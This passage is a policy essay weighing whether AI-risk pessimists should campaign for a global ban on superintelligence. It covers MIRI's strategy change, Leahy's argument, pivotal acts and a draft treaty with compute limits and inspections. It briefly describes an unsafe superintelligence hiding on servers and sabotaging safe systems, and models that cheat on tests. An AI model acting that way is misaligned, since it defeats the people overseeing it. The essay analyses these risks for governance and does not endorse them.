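The calculation also counts only whether humanity survives, so it ignores the people AI could save from dying of disease and the harm a ban might do to political freedom. And it assumes that governments will not adopt a ban unless somebody campaigns for one. If they might adopt one anyway, for example after a disaster, *q* should be the amount by which the campaign raises the chance of a ban.

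### Whether failure would be catastrophic

Someone can believe that alignment will fail and still oppose a ban. *Risk of AI deceleration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who does not think future AGI can be aligned with humans. The author had left alignment researchers alone because their work seemed harmless and might one day prove this opinion wrong, but objected when the researchers began to lobby governments and a 2023 open letter called for a pause on training the most powerful models. This position is consistent if the person holding it thinks that unaligned AI would not be a catastrophe, or that slowing AI development would make matters worse.

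Other critics think catastrophe is unlikely. In May 2024, when MIRI announced that it would try to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, a commenter replied that several people there seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80 percent, while the commenter put it below 20 percent. The commenter thought MIRI's arguments relied too much on analogies and had produced no novel predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. The commenter also expected AI to be very good for people now alive, who would lose that benefit if it were stopped.

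Someone who puts doom at 20 percent has a *p* of 80 percent. Suppose that a ban would raise this to 90 percent, and that a failed campaign would lower it by 5 points. The campaign then needs a 33 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, the same as for the moderate in the table. If a ban would leave survival at 80 percent or less, because of other dangers that aligned AI could have averted, the campaign is not worthwhile however likely it is to succeed. The argument from pessimism does not work for someone this optimistic, because it depends on having little to lose. There can still be a case for a ban on other grounds, as the earlier discussion of a 10 percent risk showed.

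The complaint about predictions is a fair reason to distrust the 80 percent figure, but it doesn't establish the 20 percent figure. Other commenters pointed out that people can sometimes predict an endpoint without predicting the path to it. One noted that scientists can forecast the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. Another replied that someone who can forecast the climate in 2100 can usually say something about 2040 too. It would be reasonable to ask pessimists for intermediate forecasts like this, such as how they expect the behavior of AI models to change as the models become more capable.

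### Whether alignment is still the better bet

In the most direct reply to the June 2022 version, a commenter denied that anyone had shown alignment to be probably infeasible. The commenter said that MIRI had had about a dozen people working on it for a decade, most of whom spent most of that time on something other than the core problems. The commenter argued that the failure of so few people was much weaker evidence of difficulty than mathematicians' failure to settle whether P equals NP, a famous problem about which computations can be done quickly. The commenter expected alignment to be "orders of magnitude easier" than a moratorium.

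If this is true, it answers the argument that pessimism favours a ban. Suppose alignment has a 5 percent chance of success, and "orders of magnitude" means that a moratorium's chance is a hundred times smaller. The moratorium then has a 0.05 percent chance, far below the 1.8 percent in the first row of the table. Someone with these estimates can be very pessimistic about alignment and still think that campaigning for a ban is a mistake.

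The evidence for the factor of a hundred applies equally to a ban. Alignment might be easier than it looks because few people have tried it, but almost nobody had seriously tried to get a ban by 2022 either. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people working on AI in total. When it was written, seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees were on its scalable alignment team. These figures support the idea that alignment was neglected. Nobody has produced a comparable count of people working on an international ban at the time, but the number was surely much smaller.

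MIRI's defender on the Effective Altruism Forum had a better argument for treating alignment and a ban differently. The difficulty of alignment is mostly unknown because it depends on technical questions that nobody can yet answer. People know much more about the difficulty of international agreements, and the defender argued that humanity had never succeeded at a political task remotely as hard as an effective global moratorium of 50 years or more. The rules would also have to block many other things, since nobody knows exactly which algorithms or how much computing power could produce an AGI.

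This is a good reason not to give alignment a zero chance of success, because someone who doesn't know how hard a problem is should leave some probability that it is easy. But it also makes the person less of a pessimist. Suppose someone gives alignment a 30 percent chance for this reason and a global moratorium a 1 percent chance. They can reasonably prefer alignment, and the argument from pessimism doesn't apply to them.

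A commenter on LessWrong suggested that even a strong pessimist could continue with alignment by "playing their outs", which means acting as if alignment is easy, because if it is hard "we're doomed anyways". Card players do this when only one card can save them, playing as though they will draw it. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that alignment is hard and will certainly fail, and a 10 percent chance that it is easy enough to succeed half the time. The overall chance of survival is then 5 percent. More alignment research might raise the chance of success in the easy case from 50 to 60 percent, which would raise the overall chance to 6 percent.

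But "doomed anyways" assumes there will be no ban. If a ban would give humanity a 60 percent chance whether alignment is hard or easy, almost all of its value comes in the case where alignment is hard. A campaign with a 3 percent chance of winning would then add about 1.6 percentage points, more than the research adds. With a 1 percent chance of winning, it would add only about half a point. A player who looks for outs should therefore count the ban as one, but whether it is a better out than research again depends on the campaign's estimated chance of winning.

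### Whether both could be hopeless

The 2021 commenter who thought that we might just be doomed was consistent, because a ban could fail even if it is no harder than alignment. When both projects have almost no chance, people may also feel that comparing them is pointless and that they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

People who work on alignment while expecting it to fail have already rejected the view that a small chance of success is not worth pursuing. In practice, nobody can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million when the event has no precedent. A pessimist who puts alignment at one in a thousand could need a campaign for a ban to have a chance as high as one in 600 before favouring it. Saying "there's no way governments would coordinate" does not show that the chance is lower than that, because people say such things about events they would put at 5 percent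 if asked to bet.

More troublingly, the two failures may have the same cause. Companies may fail at alignment because they hurry, ignore warnings and reward people who ship products. Governments with those habits would also fail to agree on a ban. So the pessimist's reasons for expecting alignment to fail may also be reasons to expect a ban to fail.

This would weaken but not destroy the case for a campaign. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the world is careful. A careful world has a 25 percent chance of succeeding at alignment and a 25 percent chance of adopting a ban if people campaign for one, and a careless world has no chance of either. Alignment and a ban then each have a 5 percent chance overall. If a ban gives a 60 percent chance of survival, and we ignore the downsides of failed campaigns, the campaign adds 1.75 percentage points to the chance of survival. It would have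 added 2.75 points if the two 5 percent chances had been independent. The campaign adds less here because it can succeed only in a careful world, which already had a 25 percent chance of succeeding at alignment.

The two tasks also differ in how well they tolerate mistakes. According to *AGI Ruin*, most of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the first critical try. With a treaty, governments might find and fix gaps in time, as they have done with tax law for centuries. A society that makes many mistakes but usually notices them could therefore manage a ban and still fail at alignment. The ban would also fail if a violation went unnoticed for long enough, and the risk of that depends on how well inspectors can check compliance.

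Estimates of political feasibility can also be partly self-fulfilling. MIRI's defender on the Effective Altruism Forum admitted this while explaining when someone might avoid saying that a worldwide break from AGI work "isn't available to us". An international institution may be useless unless it is complete. In that case, Alice will not spend years working on it if she thinks that Bob will refuse to cooperate, or that Carol expects Dan to refuse, even though each of them might be willing if the others were. The defender thought a worldwide halt so unlikely that saying so did no harm, and he may have been right. Still, if nobody supports a ban because everybody has heard that a campaign would fail, the lack of support is not good evidence that it would.

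### Who should do the work

The fourth premise is about what one more person's effort would add, and skills in one project may be of little use in the other. MIRI's defender made a related objection that the effective altruism movement, to which many of these people belong, had not shown it could succeed at political tasks far harder than any accomplished before.

No movement could pass that test in advance, but there was some evidence that beginners could at least get a hearing. A commenter from a small Dutch nonprofit reported in 2022 that in less than a year the group had placed four of six opinion pieces on the danger from AGI in leading newspapers. It had no famous members and had mostly funded this work itself. A well-known former journalist and member of parliament advised it on how to approach the media, which suggests that groups can hire some of the skills they lack. However, getting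 into newspapers is much easier than getting a treaty.

The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that MIRI should probably keep working on alignment, its comparative advantage. But he also wanted MIRI to call publicly and loudly for a moratorium, which would take no more than a blog post or a press release. The objection from skills does not apply here, because a researcher can support a ban without leaving the laboratory, just as a doctor can support a ban on cigarette advertising without becoming a lobbyist. A pessimist would have reason to refuse only if the call itself would do harm, or if the pessimist does not want a ban.

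People also have more than two options. The commenter who wrote of monsters reduced the choice to alignment or a moratorium, but the 2021 post had already suggested several ways to slow AGI that fall short of a ban. Others put their hopes in human enhancement or in companies' voluntary safety practices. Someone who rejects a ban may therefore be backing another plan rather than giving up. In the algebra, all these alternatives count toward *p*, and one of them might be a better use of effort than either alignment or a ban. Pessimists who have a third plan should answer the argument by saying what the plan is and why it has better odds.

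A whole field can also divide its effort. The first hundred people to work on a neglected project usually find the easiest opportunities, leaving less for the next thousand. If both alignment and a ban have some chance, it would be surprising if the best division put everyone on one of them. MIRI's defender wrote that alignment was a far more important use of additional resources, but that people should try both if there were sane ways to do so. The two sides were closer on this point than their language suggested, and mostly disagreed about how much effort each project should get.

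### MIRI as a test case

MIRI fits the description in the argument better than any other organization. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone, yet MIRI was not campaigning for a ban. Soares thought that Earth should ideally pause work that leads to AGI, but that this option was not available. MIRI later began campaigning for a halt, so we can examine whether deeper pessimism was enough to change its position.

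*AGI Ruin* presents MIRI's case against a ban from before it changed its position. Yudkowsky wrote that we cannot just "decide not to build AGI" because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers constantly improve and publish their algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do the same. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software halted worldwide. He thought that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

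This case against a ban has a gap. If alignment needs a hundred years of ordinary science, postponing the deadline is exactly what would help, and the essay names the condition under which restraint would do more than postpone it. Yudkowsky evidently thought governments would never meet this condition, but the essay argues at length only that alignment is difficult. The political claim gets a few sentences, and the main evidence for it is that some large developers had leaders who openly disdained talk of AGI safety.

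In March 2023, nine months after the essay had treated a ban as out of reach, Yudkowsky called for one in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an article for *TIME* magazine. He had not signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. Making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more, he argued, so six months would hardly matter. In terms of the algebra, the pause was easier to win than a ban but left the chance of survival almost unchanged.

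He proposed an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. As a last resort, they would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. These terms respond to the objections in *AGI Ruin* that chips are everywhere and that algorithms keep improving. His view of what a ban would require had hardly changed, but he had become willing to ask for one. He wrote that he and his partner would regard its adoption as a miracle.

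According to its strategy update of January 2024, MIRI changed course because it had less hope in technical work and more in persuasion, both as a result of recent events. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some MIRI staff expected. Persuasion had also gone better than expected. The *TIME* article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and many people without technical training reacted to it sensibly. Hundreds of scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum that majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI would not have predicted this at the beginning of the year.

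The order of events suggests that the second reason mattered more. MIRI had been extremely pessimistic about alignment since at least 2021, and that had not led it to campaign for a ban. The algebra supports this. Suppose the chance of survival under a ban is 60 percent, and a failed campaign lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point. If MIRI's estimate for alignment fell from 10 percent to 5, the chance of a ban needed to justify campaigning would fall only from 2.0 to 1.8 percent. More pessimism changes this threshold little for somebody who is already very pessimistic, whereas raising the estimate of a ban from 1 percent to 3 would reverse the decision.

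More pessimism could also have mattered by making the research that MIRI gave up seem less promising, so that MIRI would lose little by moving people out of it. If the loss is 0.2 points instead of one, a campaign needs only about a 0.4 percent chance of success. Some commenters thought the loss was greater, because MIRI's apparent surrender had demoralized young people who might have solved the problem. Pessimism alone was not enough to make MIRI pursue a ban, though one of its defenders said he would be much less eager for government intervention without the premise that alignment will come too late.

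This gives some support to critics of the old strategy. MIRI had dismissed a ban because of an estimate it had hardly tested. When it did test it, with a podcast interview and a magazine article, the response was more favorable than it expected. A small attempt at persuasion is worthwhile partly because it helps show whether a larger one could succeed, and MIRI could have made one years earlier. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, sees an earlier error. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running series of comments, he says he thinks early AI safety people made a clear mistake by not emphasizing enough that solving alignment might not be feasible. If they had, they might have looked into political alternatives sooner. It is less clear that they would have succeeded, because before ChatGPT they had no widely used product to point to.

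MIRI's experience is weaker evidence about the ban itself. Readers and senators took the danger more seriously than expected, but a treaty that closes data centers in several countries would require much more, and MIRI still thought its policy work would very probably fail. In its communications strategy of May 2024, it called a worldwide shutdown the most viable path, but worried that legislators would turn strong proposals into ineffective compromises. Its plan depends on other people coming to share its pessimism, because it expected governments to pass and enforce strong enough laws only if policymakers truly understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

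Thiergart, a dissenter inside MIRI, accepted much of this but reached a different conclusion about where to direct effort. She wanted MIRI's research to support regulators, for instance by working out how to base safety standards on sound measurements. She thought government science advisers, regulators and decision makers at AI companies lacked strong technical arguments for the risk, and that such arguments would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing the companies and building a consensus among researchers than from hoping for substantial regulation.

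## Whether building AI safely would need a ban as well

Researchers who want to build AI safely may also need governments to impose something much like a ban. If superintelligence is easier to build without solving alignment, a team that builds it safely must also stop every other team from building it unsafely. Both plans would then face the political difficulty of a ban, so that difficulty would not be an objection to the ban alone.

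To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose researchers have a 10 percent chance of solving alignment in time, and governments have a 5 percent chance of stopping everybody who would build superintelligence without the solution. Building safely requires both, so if the two are independent, it has a 0.5 percent chance, compared with 5 percent for a ban alone. But a working solution might make other developers easier to persuade or to stop. If it raised the 5 percent to 60, building safely would have a 6 percent chance, slightly better than the ban's. So the argument depends on how much a solution would change what other people do.

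### Leahy's argument

Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who campaigns against building artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued for a ban in *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* (April 2026). He grants his opponents the hardest part, that a research program could produce a superintelligence its makers could control, but argues that nobody could complete it without learning a great deal about how to build intelligence in general. He thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence is "vastly easier to build" and lies on the same technical path, so the team would know how to make the dangerous kind first. The team might then make one by accident, or somebody might leave with the knowledge or learn it from the team's papers.

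According to a commenter's summary, Leahy thinks such a project could work only with absolute secrecy and control, a method so unusual that it teaches nothing about building unsafe systems, or a global ban.

In *The Three Filters*, Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, claims that all alignment work also makes AI more capable. If true, this would be a reason to doubt that such a method exists. Better tools for reading a model's internal workings, for example, would show engineers how to modify it. Engineers could measure gains in capability automatically, but a person with good judgment would have to assess each change in safety. The claim is too broad, since a test that catches a model lying may persuade a company not to release it, and the test doesn't make the model better at anything. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could learn to control a superintelligence without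 learning much about how to make one.

Secrecy looks no easier, because it would have to withstand foreign intelligence services. A commenter on *The Three Filters* estimated that Anthropic was at least a year from reaching SL-4, the second-highest of five levels on a common security scale for AI developers.

### One project for the whole world

Governments could ban superintelligence everywhere except in one laboratory that they run together. Leahy offers his argument as the rationale for such plans, including the MAGIC proposal. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a joint project would need a ban everywhere else, but they reject the laboratory on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an international team of alchemists can no more turn lead into gold than a single alchemist can.

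Yudkowsky and Soares also distrust the people who would run it. A director would have to turn down thousands of proposals, probably for decades, while scientists promised that slightly looser rules would let them cure cancer. The operators at Chernobyl went ahead with their disastrous safety test after three aborted attempts, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that three delays are about as many as people can bear. Two disasters can't establish this, because we rarely hear about agencies that delayed a fourth time and avoided an accident. But the director's job would still be very unpleasant, and one lapse might be enough to cause a disaster.

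A joint laboratory could make a ban easier or harder to negotiate. Governments might sign more readily if they got a share of the results, but they would also have to agree on who directs the laboratory and what goals its superintelligence should have. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared an international monopoly on advanced AI with a non-proliferation regime and a system based on verification. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

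### Letting the first safe AI stop the others

Some researchers hope a treaty won't be needed, because the first aligned system could prevent dangerous rivals. They call this a pivotal act. According to *What are "pivotal acts"?*, the term commonly means an action that greatly delays AI progress or limits who can build dangerous AI. Yudkowsky, who coined it, meant an act that uses powerful AI and makes a large positive difference a billion years later. *We should think about the pivotal act again* gives two of his examples: burning all GPUs (the chips that train AI models) and subtly altering them so that nobody can train AI on them.

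A pivotal act of this kind is a ban that one team imposes on everybody else. In *Pivotal act intentions*, Andrew Critch criticizes the belief that an AI team should forcibly shut down all other AGI projects, even if it does so without violence. He thinks the arguments for this belief are flawed and that it harms the institutions that adopt it. A company that says it will use its AI to shut down everyone else's gives foreign governments a reason to attack it first. Perfect alignment would not reassure them, since the AI would be aligned with somebody else. Leahy calls any unilateral attempt to build superintelligence an open threat of violent conquest.

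The plan may also be unworkable. A commenter on Critch's post asked what the team would do after melting the chips, when every government on Earth would consider it an enemy. The nearest government might arrest the team's members and use the team's AI for something else. People could also build new chips, and to prevent that, the team would have to watch the world's factories indefinitely, which comes close to governing the world.

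Yudkowsky himself raises a technical objection, which Critch quotes and agrees with in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Yudkowsky says that nothing an AI could do is both weak enough to be safe because of that weakness and powerful enough to keep everyone else from building AGI. The team would therefore have to align a very powerful system before it could protect anybody, and pessimists expect that step to fail.

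Defenders reply that a pivotal act doesn't have to be a coup. Governments could use limited AI systems to improve cybersecurity and track chips, which would make an international moratorium last longer. That seems much better than destroying other people's property, but it still requires a ban because it is a way to enforce one.

### Making safety pay

Nobody would need to force companies to build AI safely if customers preferred safe AI anyway. One commenter told Leahy that people who build AI for any purpose have to solve safety along the way. OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-3.5 toward people's goals, which made it vastly more useful than GPT-3 even though it was not vastly more intelligent. If this continues up to superintelligence, companies will sacrifice nothing by making AI safe, and a company that neglects safety will have an inferior product.

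Amadori answers that companies will make AI just safe enough to use. Software engineers will accept a model that cheats on tests now and then if they can usually catch it, though not one that cheats on every test. Companies fix the failures that customers often run into, but they get no such feedback about rare failures or about tasks nobody has yet given to an AI, such as running AI research without people. GPT-3.5 shows that some control is good for business, but not that customers would pay for the last and most important part of it.

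*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) agrees with the commercial argument that safety will become critical to AI systems' usefulness as they act more on their own, but it argues that markets and institutions adapt too slowly to be relied on alone. Its author, who works at a leading AI company, replied differently to Leahy, arguing that the world could survive an unsafe superintelligence if safe ones had the vast majority of the computing power and used some of it for defense.

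Others objected that attack can take far fewer resources than defense. An AI with very little computing power might still help someone obtain and release smallpox. The unsafe system might also have plenty of computing power. If it is easier to build, it will probably come first, and it could run undetected on its developer's own servers. Safe systems could then catch up only if the unsafe one was slow to take control and failed to sabotage them. They would also have to end up stronger than it, or at least strong enough to bargain, despite being built in a hurry. The reply might still be right, but only if safe systems get the computing power first, so it depends on safety taking little extra time, which Leahy denies.

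### A lead of months, or a textbook

If making a system safe takes four extra months, a company with a six-month lead can do that work and still finish before its rivals finish an unsafe system. But Aaron Scher of MIRI says in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that racing ahead of China would leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems. Yudkowsky would call alignment difficult if it took two extra years, which is far more time than that.

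The company also wouldn't know how many months it needed. A commenter on Leahy's post argues that no developer can tell how far it is from a safe design, and that each will fear that a rival will use the same methods to build something that kills everyone. So each has a reason to deploy too early. Amadori expects governments to make this worse by seizing the leading project, or stealing its work, once they understand what is at stake.

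A company that builds safe AI first must still stop its rivals, outcompete them or persuade them to use its methods.

Developers might be easy to persuade if the safe methods were simple to use. Another commenter imagined a textbook with instructions for building safe superintelligence, simple enough that most developers would follow them, since they don't want to die either. The commenter thought a ban would provide the time to write the textbook, and would prefer 30 years of work on aligning systems like Mythos, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, before anyone goes further. This plan starts with a strict ban, but developers might need much less policing once the textbook exists.

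A few people would still be careless, or would use a well-controlled superintelligence to hurt others. Governments handle such people in aviation by licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft, without needing to ban flying. Similar rules could work for superintelligence if safe systems could contain the occasional violation, but they would not be enough if one violation could kill everybody.

### Three strategies compared

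How well these replies work depends on how hard alignment is and on how soon the dangerous systems arrive. Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke used these two variables to compare three strategies in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), a study from the research group Convergence Analysis:

- *Cooperative development* lets several developers continue under national and international rules. The responsible ones use their lead to build defenses, such as better cybersecurity, before others catch up.
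- *Strategic advantage* means that the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to a dominant position.
- A *global moratorium* slows or halts development above some level of capability.

The table shows the strategy they prefer in each case. The times measure how long it will be until AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

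| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (current methods work) | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (experimental methods work) | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
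| Very hard or impossible | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially under 10 years | Cooperative development |

The bottom right cell looks odd, because cooperation cannot make an impossible task possible. Martin and colleagues think that researchers might find a safer kind of AI with so much time, and that a campaign for a moratorium could use up its political capital too early. They add that governments can move from cooperative development to a moratorium by tightening the rules, whereas a race is very hard to stop. For someone sure that alignment is impossible, cooperative development therefore makes sense only as a way to prepare for a ban.

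The table assumes that all three strategies are feasible. Martin and colleagues separately rank them by how easily advocates could get governments to adopt them, with cooperative development first, strategic advantage second and a moratorium last. This ranking seems to contradict the claim that a ban is no harder than the alternatives, but it explicitly leaves out the chance that a strategy succeeds once governments adopt it. They also report that supporters of a moratorium say people overstate its difficulty relative to the other two strategies. Cooperative development has to maintain safety standards among competing developers while AI advances rapidly. Strategic advantage has to avoid both war and dictatorship while a government aligns its AI in a hurry. A moratorium would rely mainly on controlling computing hardware, which export controls already do in part.

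This reply is persuasive if safety requirements would heavily burden developers. Governments can easily adopt a safety standard that burdens them little, but if compliance takes two extra years, somebody has to stop the developers who refuse. The strategy that seemed easy then becomes hard, with less time left to carry it out.

MIRI's governance researchers made a similar comparison. They rated an internationally coordinated halt as hard to implement but low in the risks of losing control of AI, misuse and war. They rated a US national project as high in the risks of war and losing control, and light regulation as high in the risks of misuse and losing control. These ratings are judgments by people who already favored a halt, so they add little independent support.

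### The dispute over uncertainty

Martin and colleagues worked out what to do if we knew how hard alignment was. A commenter objected that nobody knows this, and that misalignment would be so much worse than delay that even a modest probability of hard alignment favors a moratorium, unless the moratorium was likely to prevent good AI forever. One of the study's authors agreed that accounting for uncertainty would favor a moratorium more than the study's table does. But he replied that if alignment is feasible, a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome, because careful developers might lose their lead and never build the defenses.

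An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that alignment is easy. With cooperative development, humanity has a 95 percent chance of survival if alignment is easy and a 10 percent chance if it is hard, which averages to 78 percent. With a successful moratorium, the chance is 85 percent either way. The commenter is right that the moratorium is the better outcome, even though alignment is probably easy. But if a failed attempt would lower the 78 percent by 10 points, then by the earlier threshold calculation the attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least about a 59 percent chance of success. If failure would lower it by 2 points, about 22 percent is enough. The commenter compared cooperative development with a moratorium that works, while the author compared it with an attempt that might fail.

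### What safety would have to cost

Leahy's argument fails if nobody can build a powerful AI without also learning to control it. It also fails if superintelligences would be benevolent by default, a possibility one of his commenters raised. In either case, developers would need rules against misuse, but nobody would have to stop them from building superintelligence.

If making AI safe adds only a few months to development, the argument is weaker than Leahy makes it sound. A leading company could accept that delay, and its rivals might too if they believed in the danger. Governments would have to enforce only a short delay, which is much easier than enforcing a ban for decades. If safety adds years, the argument holds unless one team can impose its will on the world. A pessimist who expects a delay of years can't reject a ban as politically impossible and then rely on a plan that needs one.

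Pessimists about alignment can still deny that building AI safely would need a ban if they think alignment is hard to discover but easy to use. Doctors took centuries to learn that washing their hands prevents infections, even though washing takes only a minute. If alignment is like this, a solution might spread without a ban, but not necessarily quickly. When Ignaz Semmelweis showed in the 1840s that handwashing saved the lives of women in childbirth, many doctors refused to believe him.

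## What a ban would prohibit and how it could be checked

Governments that want to stop superintelligence, or stop only those who would build it carelessly, have to specify what they forbid. In 2022, a LessWrong commenter gave serious policy work a better than even chance of success, and a skeptic asked for a description of the ban detailed enough to be a law.

The skeptic considered several versions of a ban. An approval office could read every program before anyone ran it, but the technology industry would fight the office, and the office would struggle to hire people who could tell AGI code from other code. Lawyers could instead look for people who broke a list of rules, but that would mostly stop people from breaking the rules in public. For example, American road safety officials knew to send a cease-and-desist letter to George Hotz, a programmer working on self-driving cars, only because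 he had posted videos of his work. A law against AI that murders people or overthrows the government would add little, because both acts are already crimes and the person to worry about is someone who runs a program honestly believing it is harmless.

Companies might also move abroad. An American office might learn little about what DeepMind did in London, and Canada, which is proud of its AI industry, might not set up an office. When the US federal government stopped funding stem cell research, California funded it instead.

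The commenter agreed that simply announcing a ban on AGI would be incoherent, but thought regulating AGI would be much easier than regulating finance. If an AGI project costs more than a billion dollars, there may be fewer than 20 firms in the Western world to watch, and each has a reason to report rivals who cheat. The commenter also didn't expect countries to compete to attract companies that most experts thought might kill everyone.

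The two came closest to agreeing on a limit on computing power. An official can measure how much computing a company does without judging its ideas. But such a limit would work only if dangerous AI needs a lot of computing. The commenter thought policy would probably not help much if as many groups could build AGI as can run a hedge fund. Neither knew how to stop volunteers from pooling their home computers, and the commenter thought nobody could ever regulate secret government supercomputers.

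### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a much fuller answer to the skeptic. MIRI published it in November 2025, and a shorter version appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. The treaty has fifteen articles, and Scher and colleagues describe many of its numbers as guesses that need further study.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. At first, they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body would track chips, review training runs and rule on research. Its director could tighten the rules immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could agree to follow the rules without signing, as it does with the Nuclear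 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not use this definition as a test, because a system that met it might kill people before the test was complete. The agreement would therefore limit training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
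| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The law would presume that anyone who exceeds these limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. This answers the skeptic's objection about the honest programmer, because a prosecutor would not have to show what the programmer intended or what the program would have done. But the law would also forbid training many harmless models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what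 a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before the model is trained.

Governments can do little to enforce the limits unless they know where the chips are. Under the agreement, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, must be in a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to give anything up. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Members would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, although the search for the smallest ones is expected to continue for two years. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center. This is feasible because the industry is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines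 that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

Owners could keep their registered chips and use them to run existing models. To check that nobody was training new models, the technical body could post inspectors, install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work. It could also require slow cables between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

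The agreement also restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would bring it much closer to superintelligence or greatly reduce the computing it needs
- ways to spread training across many sites, or otherwise to evade the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The ban would prohibit some of this research and make the rest "controlled", meaning that a government would watch it and let the technical body review it. Members would not be allowed to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. To check that nobody is doing it, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in selected organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

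When one country accuses another of cheating, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage or bomb the facilities, and the others promise not to retaliate if the attack was necessary and proportionate.

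A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and first surrender or disable its AI chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still attack its AI projects after it leaves. A small country might accept these terms, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China giving up its best computers in order to leave. The paper mentions a stronger option, not included in the draft, that would let each superpower permanently shut down the other's chips by remote control.

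The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have been solving related problems for years and have agreed on methods for superintelligence. Governments might also require strong protections against misuse.

### What its authors concede

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today. They add that progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

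The word "today" matters in this claim because the agreement mainly controls the training of new models. If a model already exists that can do serious AI research, inspectors must also check what people use it for. That is much harder than detecting training, since the same chips might be answering customers' questions or designing a better training method. The paper says the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. If upcoming models can automate AI research, as Meta's Alexandr Wang has warned they might, a treaty signed in 2027 would need controls that this draft mostly lacks.

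The council's rules are another weakness. A surprise inspection needs the consent of every council member, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own soil. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. An earlier version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of fifteen that could order an inspection by majority vote. The change may make the treaty easier for a superpower to sign, but each superpower must then rely on its own spies to catch the other violating the treaty. A veto would at least look suspicious, and the other side could respond by withdrawing from it.

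### The 2023 compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which is older than MIRI's draft, also set the prohibition at 10^24 FLOP. Developers working between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following suitable safety rules. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, and members could leave with six months' notice.

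This draft is stricter than MIRI's in one respect. It forbids countries to possess or use systems above the limit, as well as to develop them. Read literally, it would outlaw GPT-4, which took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. But it leaves enforcement mostly to later talks. Countries would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate in good faith to create an agency that could check the reports.

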